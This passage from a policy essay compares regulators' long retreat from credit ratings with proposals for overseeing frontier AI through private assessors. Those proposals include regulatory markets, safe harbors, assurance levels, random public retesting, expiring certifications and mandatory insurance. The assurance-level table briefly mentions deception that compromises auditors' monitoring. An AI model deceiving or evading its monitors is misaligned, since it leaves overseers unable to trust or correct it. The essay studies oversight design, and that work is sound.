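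In 2016 the European Commission concluded that no feasible alternative could replace ratings entirely, and ratings were still in the bank capital rules when the 2020 target date passed. The EU made less progress than the United States in removing ratings, but it avoided adopting substitutes that it considered worse.

Supervisors in the EU and the UK also test ratings before relying on them. Fitch described their method to the NAIC in August 2026, according to minutes in the NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force* (2026). For each level of risk, the supervisors compare the share of an agency's rated borrowers that defaulted within three years with a benchmark range. They then consider qualitative factors, discuss the result with the agency and consult the public. If one agency's A-rated borrowers default as often as another's BBB-rated ones, supervisors can treat the two agencies' A ratings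 differently.

In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, proposed replacing ratings of companies with simple measures such as revenue and debt. Critics objected that these measures were poor guides to risk across different countries and industries, and the committee restored ratings to its proposal a year later.

The Basel Committee's final standard, agreed in 2017, requires banks to do their own due diligence, which can raise a loan's capital requirement but not lower it. A loan to a company rated A normally needs $4 of capital per $100 under the standard's 50% risk weight. If the bank's own analysis shows more risk than the rating implies, the requirement must rise to at least $6. The bank therefore gains nothing from an optimistic analysis, but it also has little reason to look hard for risks that would cost it money.

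Countries that prohibit the regulatory use of ratings can follow a separate version of the Basel standard. This version exists largely for the United States because, as the law firm Chapman and Cutler notes, ratings are an important part of Basel's risk weights and section 939A requires American regulators to remove them from their rules. For exposures to companies, it mostly distinguishes investment grade from everything else, so it is less sensitive to risk than the version that uses ratings.

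### How far reliance fell

Official reviews found good progress on the rules themselves. Investment Executive reported that an early FSB peer review found the United States had gone furthest, the EU had made significant progress and most other places were slower. In 2016 the Office of Financial Research, a US Treasury body, reported that federal regulators had rewritten most of the rules that relied on ratings.

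Behavior changed much less than the law did. In March 2020, when the pandemic froze the bond market, the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy corporate bonds for the first time. It decided which companies qualified mainly by their ratings, with BBB- as the usual minimum. The program was emergency lending, not a regulation, so it did not violate section 939A. The Federal Reserve had to decide on hundreds of companies within weeks, and it had no other measure it could apply so quickly that everyone would also accept.

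Private contracts use ratings for a similar reason. If a lender and a borrower agree that the interest rate will rise when the borrower becomes riskier, they need a measure of risk that neither controls. If they used the lender's own assessment, the lender could overstate the risk to collect more interest. Pension funds likewise tell their managers to hold investment-grade bonds because a trustee can check compliance in minutes.

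Moody's revenue from ratings rose from about $1.5 billion in 2010 to about $3.8 billion in 2024. This counts against the strongest version of Partnoy's argument, that ratings sell mainly because they confer legal permission. If that were true, demand should have fallen when federal regulators withdrew much of that permission. But the revenue growth is an imperfect test, because ratings kept their legal force in Europe and for American insurers, and companies borrowed far more in 2024 than in 2010.

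### The dispute over insurers' private ratings

American life insurers provide a better test, because a rating still directly reduces the capital they need for most bonds. In *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026), NAIC staff explain that regulators use ratings to save resources, but are moving from "blind reliance" to "informed reliance". They concede that an SEC-approved agency does not have to meet any further criteria before the NAIC will use its ratings.

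The current dispute concerns private letter ratings, which an agency discloses only to the party that pays and to others who receive its permission. They have the same effect on capital as public ratings. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago paper, reports that life insurers' holdings of privately rated investments grew tenfold to $478 billion in 2025, about 8% of their main investment accounts. Many small insurers hold few or no privately rated investments, but privately rated bonds made up 9.7% of the industry's purchases in the third quarter of 2025, according to S&P Global (2026).

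Insurers say that private ratings protect confidential information about borrowers. Drexler and Polacek tested whether insurers instead wanted to save capital. In 2017 the NAIC proposed replacing its six risk categories with 20, which would raise capital requirements more for some insurers than for others. If confidentiality were the motive, both groups should have increased their use of private ratings by similar amounts. But the insurers facing larger increases in requirements turned to private ratings more.

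Privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more interest than comparable publicly rated ones. If credit risk alone explained the difference, it would imply about three notches of rating inflation. Investors also demand extra interest on bonds that are hard to sell, which ratings don't measure, so Drexler and Polacek looked at defaults separately. Privately rated bonds defaulted more often by about 0.5 percentage points overall, equivalent to one notch, and by 1.3 points among investment-grade bonds, equivalent to three.

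This is some of the best evidence for the regulatory license argument. Investors rather than borrowers pay for these ratings, and they appear to want generous ones to save capital, as McGuire of Moody's described in 1995. However, the study covers only 2020 to 2025, and more of these bonds may run into trouble, or prove sound, in a serious recession.

Other findings are more disputed. Bloomberg's *Inflated 'Private' Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (June 2026) reported on research that found private ratings systematically understated risk. KBRA, a rating agency that issues many private ratings, replied within a day in *Private Credit: Much Ado About Nothing* (2026).

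An earlier NAIC analysis found that private ratings were on average 2.74 notches higher than the assessments of the NAIC's own Securities Valuation Office, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*. Fitch used the figure to criticize smaller agencies. KBRA objected that the analysis covered only 109 of 8,152 privately rated securities and that the NAIC had withdrawn it. Both agencies have a commercial interest in the dispute, which is much harder to settle because outsiders cannot see the ratings.

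**A power to challenge ratings.** In 2023, the NAIC first discussed letting its valuation office override ratings. Money managers strongly opposed this, and Carrier Management (2023) reported that some insurers had paused certain deals until the rules became clear. The NAIC adopted a milder version in 2024 but delayed it past its planned start in January 2026, as KBRA's *Private Credit* notes. The system was ready by August.

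Under the procedure, the valuation office can flag a rating that looks unreasonable and ask the insurers that hold the security for information. They have 45 days to answer and may get 45 more. If the office's own assessment then differs from the rating by at least three notches, a panel of state regulators decides whether to disregard the rating, and an insurer can appeal.

Because the threshold is three notches, an agency could inflate every rating by two notches without triggering a removal. Even after a removal, an insurer may use another agency's rating of the same security if one exists, which gives insurers a reason to have a second rating. The NAIC expects to remove ratings only in egregious cases.

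The NAIC has also hired the accounting firm PwC to help design a way to evaluate the rating agencies. According to the NAIC (2026), PwC explained that regulators convert different agencies' grades to a common scale without formally checking that the grades are equivalent. European bank supervisors already make this check.

*Insurers, rating firms push back on NAIC credit rating oversight plan* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the proposal drew about 90 pages of criticism. S&P warned that comparing agencies with one another would encourage "herd behavior", since an agency that disagreed with its rivals might look like an outlier. The objection is self-interested but sound, because a regulator who punishes disagreement will end up with agencies that all give similar ratings. Fitch suggested comparing each agency's ratings with later defaults, which avoids the problem where there is enough data,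 but there often isn't for new kinds of private debt.

In February 2023, the NAIC decided to replace ratings for collateralized loan obligations, which are tranches backed by loans to companies, with modeling by its own staff. It then postponed the change several times. After a study, the American Academy of Actuaries, a professional body, proposed keeping ratings, with new capital factors and an extra charge for some thin tranches. NAIC committees adopted this proposal in June and July 2026. In October, St. Clair (2026) reported in *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments* that insurers have also resisted a proposed change to capital rules for other asset-backed securities.

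A hack in June 2026 showed how much the NAIC depends on the agencies. Hackers got into its systems and obtained some of the agencies' data, and several agencies stopped sending their ratings. From June 18, the NAIC had to suspend the process that turns ratings into its own risk categories, and the last feeds did not return until August. In September, it told Senator Elizabeth Warren that its continuing reforms showed a system adapting to new markets, not a regulatory vacuum, according to Claims Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026). The reforms are real, but the NAIC has limited power to discipline the agencies if it cannot classify new investments without their data.

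### Why removal took more than a decade

Section 939A required agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules, where they had served many different purposes. The OCC had used ratings to limit what banks could buy, the bank regulators had used them to set capital requirements, and the SEC had used them to identify bonds that were hard to manipulate. No single substitute could serve all these purposes, so each agency had to design its own, publish it, read the objections and often start again.

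Banks and insurers had chosen investments to suit the old ratings-based capital requirements, so a sudden change could force them to sell. Borrowers had also designed securities around rating thresholds. After the 2010 standoff over expert liability, regulators had good reason to be careful about removing provisions one at a time.

Institutions that would have needed more capital or analysts under a strict substitute for credit ratings also benefited from delay. Their costs would have been immediate and easy to calculate, while policyholders and taxpayers would have benefited only in the next crisis. The 2009 insurance reform, which reduced the capital insurers needed, went through quickly.

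Little yet depends on AI assessors' results. California's legislators could remove the presumption from SB 813 by amending the bill, without having to find a substitute. If the presumption had been law for ten years, insurers might have based developers' premiums on their certificates, and hospitals might have written the certificates into purchasing contracts. Repealing it would then have disrupted those arrangements, and many contracts would have kept using the certificates anyway.

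Default records and market prices helped financial regulators replace credit ratings. A legislature that stopped relying on private judgments about catastrophic AI risk would have no such data, so it would have to rely on its own experts, whom it might not have hired.

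## Ways to use private assessors without deferring to them

A legislature that stops relying on private assessors still has to find out whether a model is dangerous. Its agencies usually lack specialists and often have no right to examine the model, so it would mostly depend on developers' claims about their own products. This is the strongest argument for private assessment, and it holds even though rating agencies and pollution auditors have failed.

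Legislators also struggle to write rules that last. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) points out that many proposed thresholds for identifying advanced models would have missed reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from extra late-stage training. The federal FRONTIER Act has a similar problem. According to the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, officials could raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it, so they could not extend the rules to a dangerous model that needed less computing.

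Congress could instead pay the federal testing center to do all the work. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), the law professor Gillian Hadfield responds that the necessary tests do not exist yet, and that somebody has to invent them and then reinvent them as models improve. Most of the money now goes into building AI, and Hadfield expects a market for assessment to attract the investment and talent needed to develop the tests.

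### Regulatory markets and their relatives

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, develop the proposal they first made several years earlier. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed AI rules, while industry bodies that have the skill lack the democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. Their scheme divides the work:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
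2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Each company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but may choose and switch.
4. The government audits the results and suspends or revokes the licenses of regulators that fall short.

The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because the license sets the required level of protection. This works if officials can measure the outcome. They can count car accidents, but the outcome in Hadfield and Clark's example for advanced AI is harder to measure. A licensed tester would have to provide "high confidence" that state-of-the-art attacks could not get a model to help someone make a biological weapon, and a government expert group would decide what counts as high confidence. The measured outcome would then be another expert opinion, so the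 license would be only as reliable as the group's judgment.

Clark and Hadfield blame weak oversight for the rating agencies' failure. The SEC approved certain agencies without supervising them. Congress gave the SEC more power in 2006 but prohibited it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. Two firms dominated the market. The SEC also could not credibly threaten to withdraw an agency's approval, because so many rules and contracts depended on the agency's ratings.

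They find the same weakness in aviation before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of its safety certification to manufacturers' own employees. One of its inspectors was responsible for nearly 400 people doing this delegated work and reviewed the work of nine of them in fiscal year 2014.

This diagnosis is fair, but it makes the proposal depend on what governments did badly. Hadfield and Clark admit that their model cannot create the political will to regulate. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies.) They hope to reduce the government's workload, since it might oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. But only about a dozen companies develop the most advanced models, so most of that reduction disappears. They also concede that a competitive market is hard to sustain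 if very few companies need regulating.

Ball's version, written while he was a fellow at Fathom, is voluntary. A developer that meets a licensed private body's standards and passes its annual audit would get a safe harbor from injury and property lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners do not compensate people defrauded by callers. He also cites estimates that only about half the money awarded in injury lawsuits reaches victims.

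The hospital case is almost exactly the kind the safe harbor would cover. The patient would get nothing from the developer unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection to smaller harms, but the patient's harm was one of those. The comparison with telephones is also incomplete, because a telephone company cannot usually train its network to refuse a fraudulent call.

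Ball would have the government revoke the licenses of negligent certifiers, which would end all their clients' protection from lawsuits at once. This is meant to stop developers from flocking to a lenient certifier by giving them a reason to avoid one with a bad reputation. But officials might hesitate to expose several large companies to lawsuits over one certifier's mistake, and the threat of revocation would then be no more credible than it was for the rating agencies.

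Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes compulsory verification for catastrophic risks and voluntary verification for harms to individuals and property. Those who volunteer would receive legal clarity, among other rewards, so the danger of deference is greater in the voluntary part. Fathom acknowledges that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than compulsory verification.

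### How much an assessment can support

Regulators can avoid some misplaced trust by finding out how thorough an assessment was. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose, with rough estimates of cost.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditors do | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Test one system from outside and rely heavily on the company's statements | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practices that differ from the paperwork |
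| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Repeat some of the company's tests, read internal records, interview staff | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Examine any model, process or decision, and monitor continuously | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Verify hardware and records on the assumption that the company may cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

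They recommend the first level as a minimum for advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A typical first-level conclusion is that three weeks of testing found no evidence of a particular ability. This is useful, but it can't support a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, because the auditors barely looked at how the company behaves. If the law attached a presumption worth $20 million to any pass, developers would buy the $300,000 audit.

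### Can a government check what it cannot do?

Weil objects that a government able to police IVOs would have much less need of them. Some arithmetic shows how far checking only a sample of the IVOs' work answers this objection.

Suppose full assessments of twelve developers would occupy 60 specialists for a year. Repeating a fifth of the work would occupy about 12 specialists. Even a small sample can deter cheating. Suppose an assessor saves $300,000 by skipping tests but would lose $8 million in future fees if caught, and a retest exposes the omission only half the time. If one assessment in ten is retested, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.5 × $8 million, or $400,000, so skipping tests is unprofitable. If one in twenty is retested, the expected penalty falls to $200,000, which is less than the assessor saves.

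Retesting only a sample of assessments reduces the hours of work much more than the range of skills required. An institute that retests one biological weapons assessment a year still needs people who understand biological weapons. Weil is therefore right that the government needs real expertise, though his opponents are right that it needs much less than if it did all the testing.

### Results as evidence

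In the simplest design, the assessor sends its full report to a regulator, who makes the decision and explains it. A favorable report does not itself give the developer permission, a presumption of compliance or a safe harbor. The regulator can accept the assessor's measurements and reject its conclusion, or ask for better evidence. A developer gains little from shopping for a lenient assessor if the regulator reads the report critically.

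But a regulator without enough staff will adopt the assessor's conclusion anyway, as a small bank might adopt a rating. According to the LessWrong post, the FRONTIER Act would create an "unprepared, underpowered office", which would have this problem.

Much depends on what happens if the regulator does nothing. If a developer may release its model unless the regulator objects within 30 days, an overworked regulator will often approve models by missing the deadline. Making developers wait for a decision avoids this, but the same regulator will then delay harmless models, and companies will press it to rely on the assessor. A legislature could require a decision only for models with the most dangerous capabilities, so that the regulator has time to read the reports on them properly.

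The regulator also needs power to act on what it reads. Fathom compared three proposals from mid-2026 that differ on this power. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act let attorneys general ask a court to stop a release, Anthropic's framework favored letting the government block or deter one, and OpenAI's gave the government only an advisory role. The FRONTIER Act would give emergency powers to the Secretary of Commerce.

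Outsiders also need published criteria to tell whether a regulator judged a report or simply endorsed it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalized in August.

### Public retesting of a sample

In the second design, a public body repeats some of each assessor's tests, chosen at random and without warning. Medical device regulators already do something similar in the Medical Device Single Audit Program, described by Clark and Hadfield. One private audit can satisfy the regulators of five countries, and officials attend some audits to check the auditors. The number of participating manufacturers grew from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to judge whether the program worked, but it shows that manufacturers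 will accept a system in which officials check the auditors.

Retesting catches invented results, skipped tests and careless measurements more readily than poor overall judgments. It also makes better payment rules possible. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a game theory model to study how governments should reward private AI regulators. In the model, paying them only for catching unsafe behavior backfires, because companies adjust to how hard the regulators are looking, and the regulators lose their reason to develop better methods. It works better to pay them unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. To apply that rule, the government has to do some testing of its own.

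Present capacity varies widely, as does the legal right to examine a model:

| Public body | Can it compel access? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US center (CAISSI) | No, it relies on voluntary agreements | Very small, without a permanent leader |
| UK AI Security Institute | No, it relies on developers' cooperation | Experienced, but developers can bypass it |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Full enforcement powers only since August 2026 |

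The American center is in the weakest position. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described it in November as a tiny division that had stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Developers and the public would struggle to trust a retest if political staff could influence which results were released.

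The center also depends on private companies for some of its tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the company Scale released DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the chemical risks of AI models. Such a partnership is a sensible way to get a test quickly, but the center could not use DualChem as an independent check on an assessor that had adopted it.

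The UK institute has much more experience and helps to improve other people's assessments. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports on the institute's technical guidance about gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate models. But Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos 5.1 without the institute's testing shows that a sampling plan does little if the developer can decline to be tested.

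The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can demand access and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. On paper, it is the best placed of the three to retest an assessor's work, but it is too early to know how often the Commission will use these powers.

### Approvals and methods that expire

Credit ratings stayed in the rules for decades partly because somebody had to act to remove them. If approvals expire, somebody must instead make the case for renewing them. Officials can then let an approval lapse without having to gather evidence for revoking it and perhaps defend that decision in court.

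A law can set expiry dates for the finding about a model, the assessor's license, and official recognition of a test method. Most proposals deal with the first two. Ball, for example, would have the government periodically audit and relicense private bodies. Recognition of a test method should have its own expiry date, because a competent assessor can keep using a test that models have learned to pass.

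Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", under which a finding remains valid only while its assumptions hold. The certificate would name the model version, its safeguards and how customers access it. A material change to any of these would suspend or downgrade the certificate until the auditor had reviewed the change. The auditor would examine slow-changing matters such as management once or twice a year, review each new release or serious incident as it happens, and monitor the model's behavior automatically.

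A fixed expiry date is still useful because a finding can become outdated even when the model has not changed. If better test methods appear at random times, a one-year approval means an average delay of six months before an assessor has to apply a new method. With a four-year certificate, which the EU's AI Act permits for some high-risk systems, the average delay is two years.

But renewal can become a formality, especially if the assessor only confirms that nothing has changed, so the law should require a fresh test using the best recognized method. Renewals also take up the time of assessors, who are scarce, and nobody has settled how large a change must be to count as material. If the threshold is too low, developers will need a new review every week, but if it is too high, they can make many small changes that together produce a different model.

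### Mandatory liability insurance

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance and leave risk assessment to insurers. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk has to pay the claims, and one that charges too much loses the customer. An insurer could employ the same specialists as an IVO, or hire an assessment firm that would answer to the insurer. The developer would get no legal shield, so the patient could still sue.

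Weil thinks officials would need no expertise in AI, because they would only have to set a minimum amount of coverage and check that insurers can pay. This is too optimistic about the minimum, since setting it requires estimating how much harm an advanced model could do. But that is easier than deciding whether each model is safe.

Weil also offers a different history of Underwriters Laboratories. It began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers. On this account, it earned its authority while it answered to the insurers who paid for its mistakes, and only later came to depend on manufacturers' fees. The history supports Weil's point about incentives, but fires were common, so the insurers soon learned which equipment was dangerous. An insurer covering a dozen AI developers, by contrast, may wait years for its first large claim, and can underprice the risk and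 still profit until then.

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect, known as moral hazard. Insurers have audited companies, enforced safety codes and paid for research, but they have also underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged clients to comply superficially or hide information.

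Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, recommends requiring coverage only for catastrophic risks, preferably from one specialized insurer that the developers own jointly. A single insurer would face no pressure to undercut rivals. But it could overlook the same risk at every developer, and the developers would own the company that assesses them. Trout would at least prohibit a developer from meeting the requirement with an insurer that it alone owns.

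In the hospital case, insurance would ensure that a liable developer could pay, but the patient would still have to prove carelessness. The insurer would also probably hire the lawyers opposing her. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that insurers will always struggle to control or price criminal misuse of AI, which is what injured her.

According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the private insurance market could absorb catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with strain, but much larger ones are all but uninsurable. Weil notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

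A simple example shows what this does to an insurer's incentives. Suppose a developer has a $10 billion policy and faces two risks each year:

| Harm | Yearly chance | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2% | $2 million | $2 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | $1 billion | $10 million |

A precaution that costs $20 million and halves the chance of the larger harm would save society an expected $500 million a year. It would save the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer has no financial reason to demand it.

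Weil accepts that insurance alone cannot handle the extreme risks. He suggests making all developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do, and adding a government backstop. He would also make insurers publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the uninsured risks. Many precautions, such as better containment during tests, reduce both large and small harms, so insurance would still reduce the extreme risks somewhat. A regulator would need to require precautions that help only against the worst catastrophes.

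### When a new test overturns an old pass

Suppose a licensed assessor passes a model on March 1 and the developer releases it the same day. On September 1, university researchers publish a new test method that shows the model can break into hospital networks without expert help. The model has not changed, and nobody has yet used it for an attack.

| Design, used alone | Who must act | On what information | How soon |
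|---|---|---|---|
| Results as evidence | The regulator | The March report and the researchers' findings | By whatever deadline the law sets; if none, perhaps never |
| Public retesting | The public institute | Its own run of the new method | Within weeks, if it has staff and access |
| One-year approval | The developer and its assessor | A new assessment | By March 1, six months later, unless the new finding ends the approval early |
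| Mandatory insurance | The insurer | The findings and the developer's answers | Within days, if the policy treats a newly found ability as a trigger; otherwise at renewal |

All four depend on someone applying the new method to the models already in use. The FRONTIER Act sets a seven-day deadline for reporting that a favorable finding no longer holds, but the seven days start only when the assessor reaches that conclusion. An assessor that never runs the new test may never reach it. A better rule would give the assessor perhaps 14 days from receiving credible notice of the method to run the test on every model it has passed or explain why it will not.

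The insurer also has conflicting incentives. Weil says an insurer would reassess a developer if, among other changes, its model showed capabilities beyond those originally evaluated. The insurer would then have a strong reason to demand a fix, but also a reason to do so quietly, because a patient's lawyer could use a public warning against the developer and so cost the insurer money. If the insurer canceled the policy instead, the developer would have to stop selling the model or find other coverage, and the public might never learn why. The law should require insurers to tell the regulator about such capabilities within a few days of discovering them.

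The regulator needs the power to restrict the model while the tests continue. The FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A developer could argue that an ability nobody has misused poses neither kind of risk. Legislators could avoid this argument by letting the regulator impose a short, narrow restriction, such as blocking the model from working on hospital systems, whenever a credible test finds a dangerous ability.

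A dispute from June 2026 shows why the information matters as much as the speed. Hadfield reports that the federal government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch, citing national security. Anthropic replied that rival models could do the same thing, and the government had shown almost none of its evidence. A public institute could have tested the rivals with the same method and given each developer its own results. If several models had the ability, restricting only one would have protected almost nobody.

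With all four designs in place, the assessor and the institute could both report by September 15, and the regulator could decide by the end of the month whether to keep, narrow or lift the restriction. The old test method would lose its recognition, and the insurer would set a new price. But if the developer had released the model for anyone to download, none of these organizations could recall the copies. In that case, the regulator would do more for patients by telling hospitals on September 1 which weaknesses to fix.
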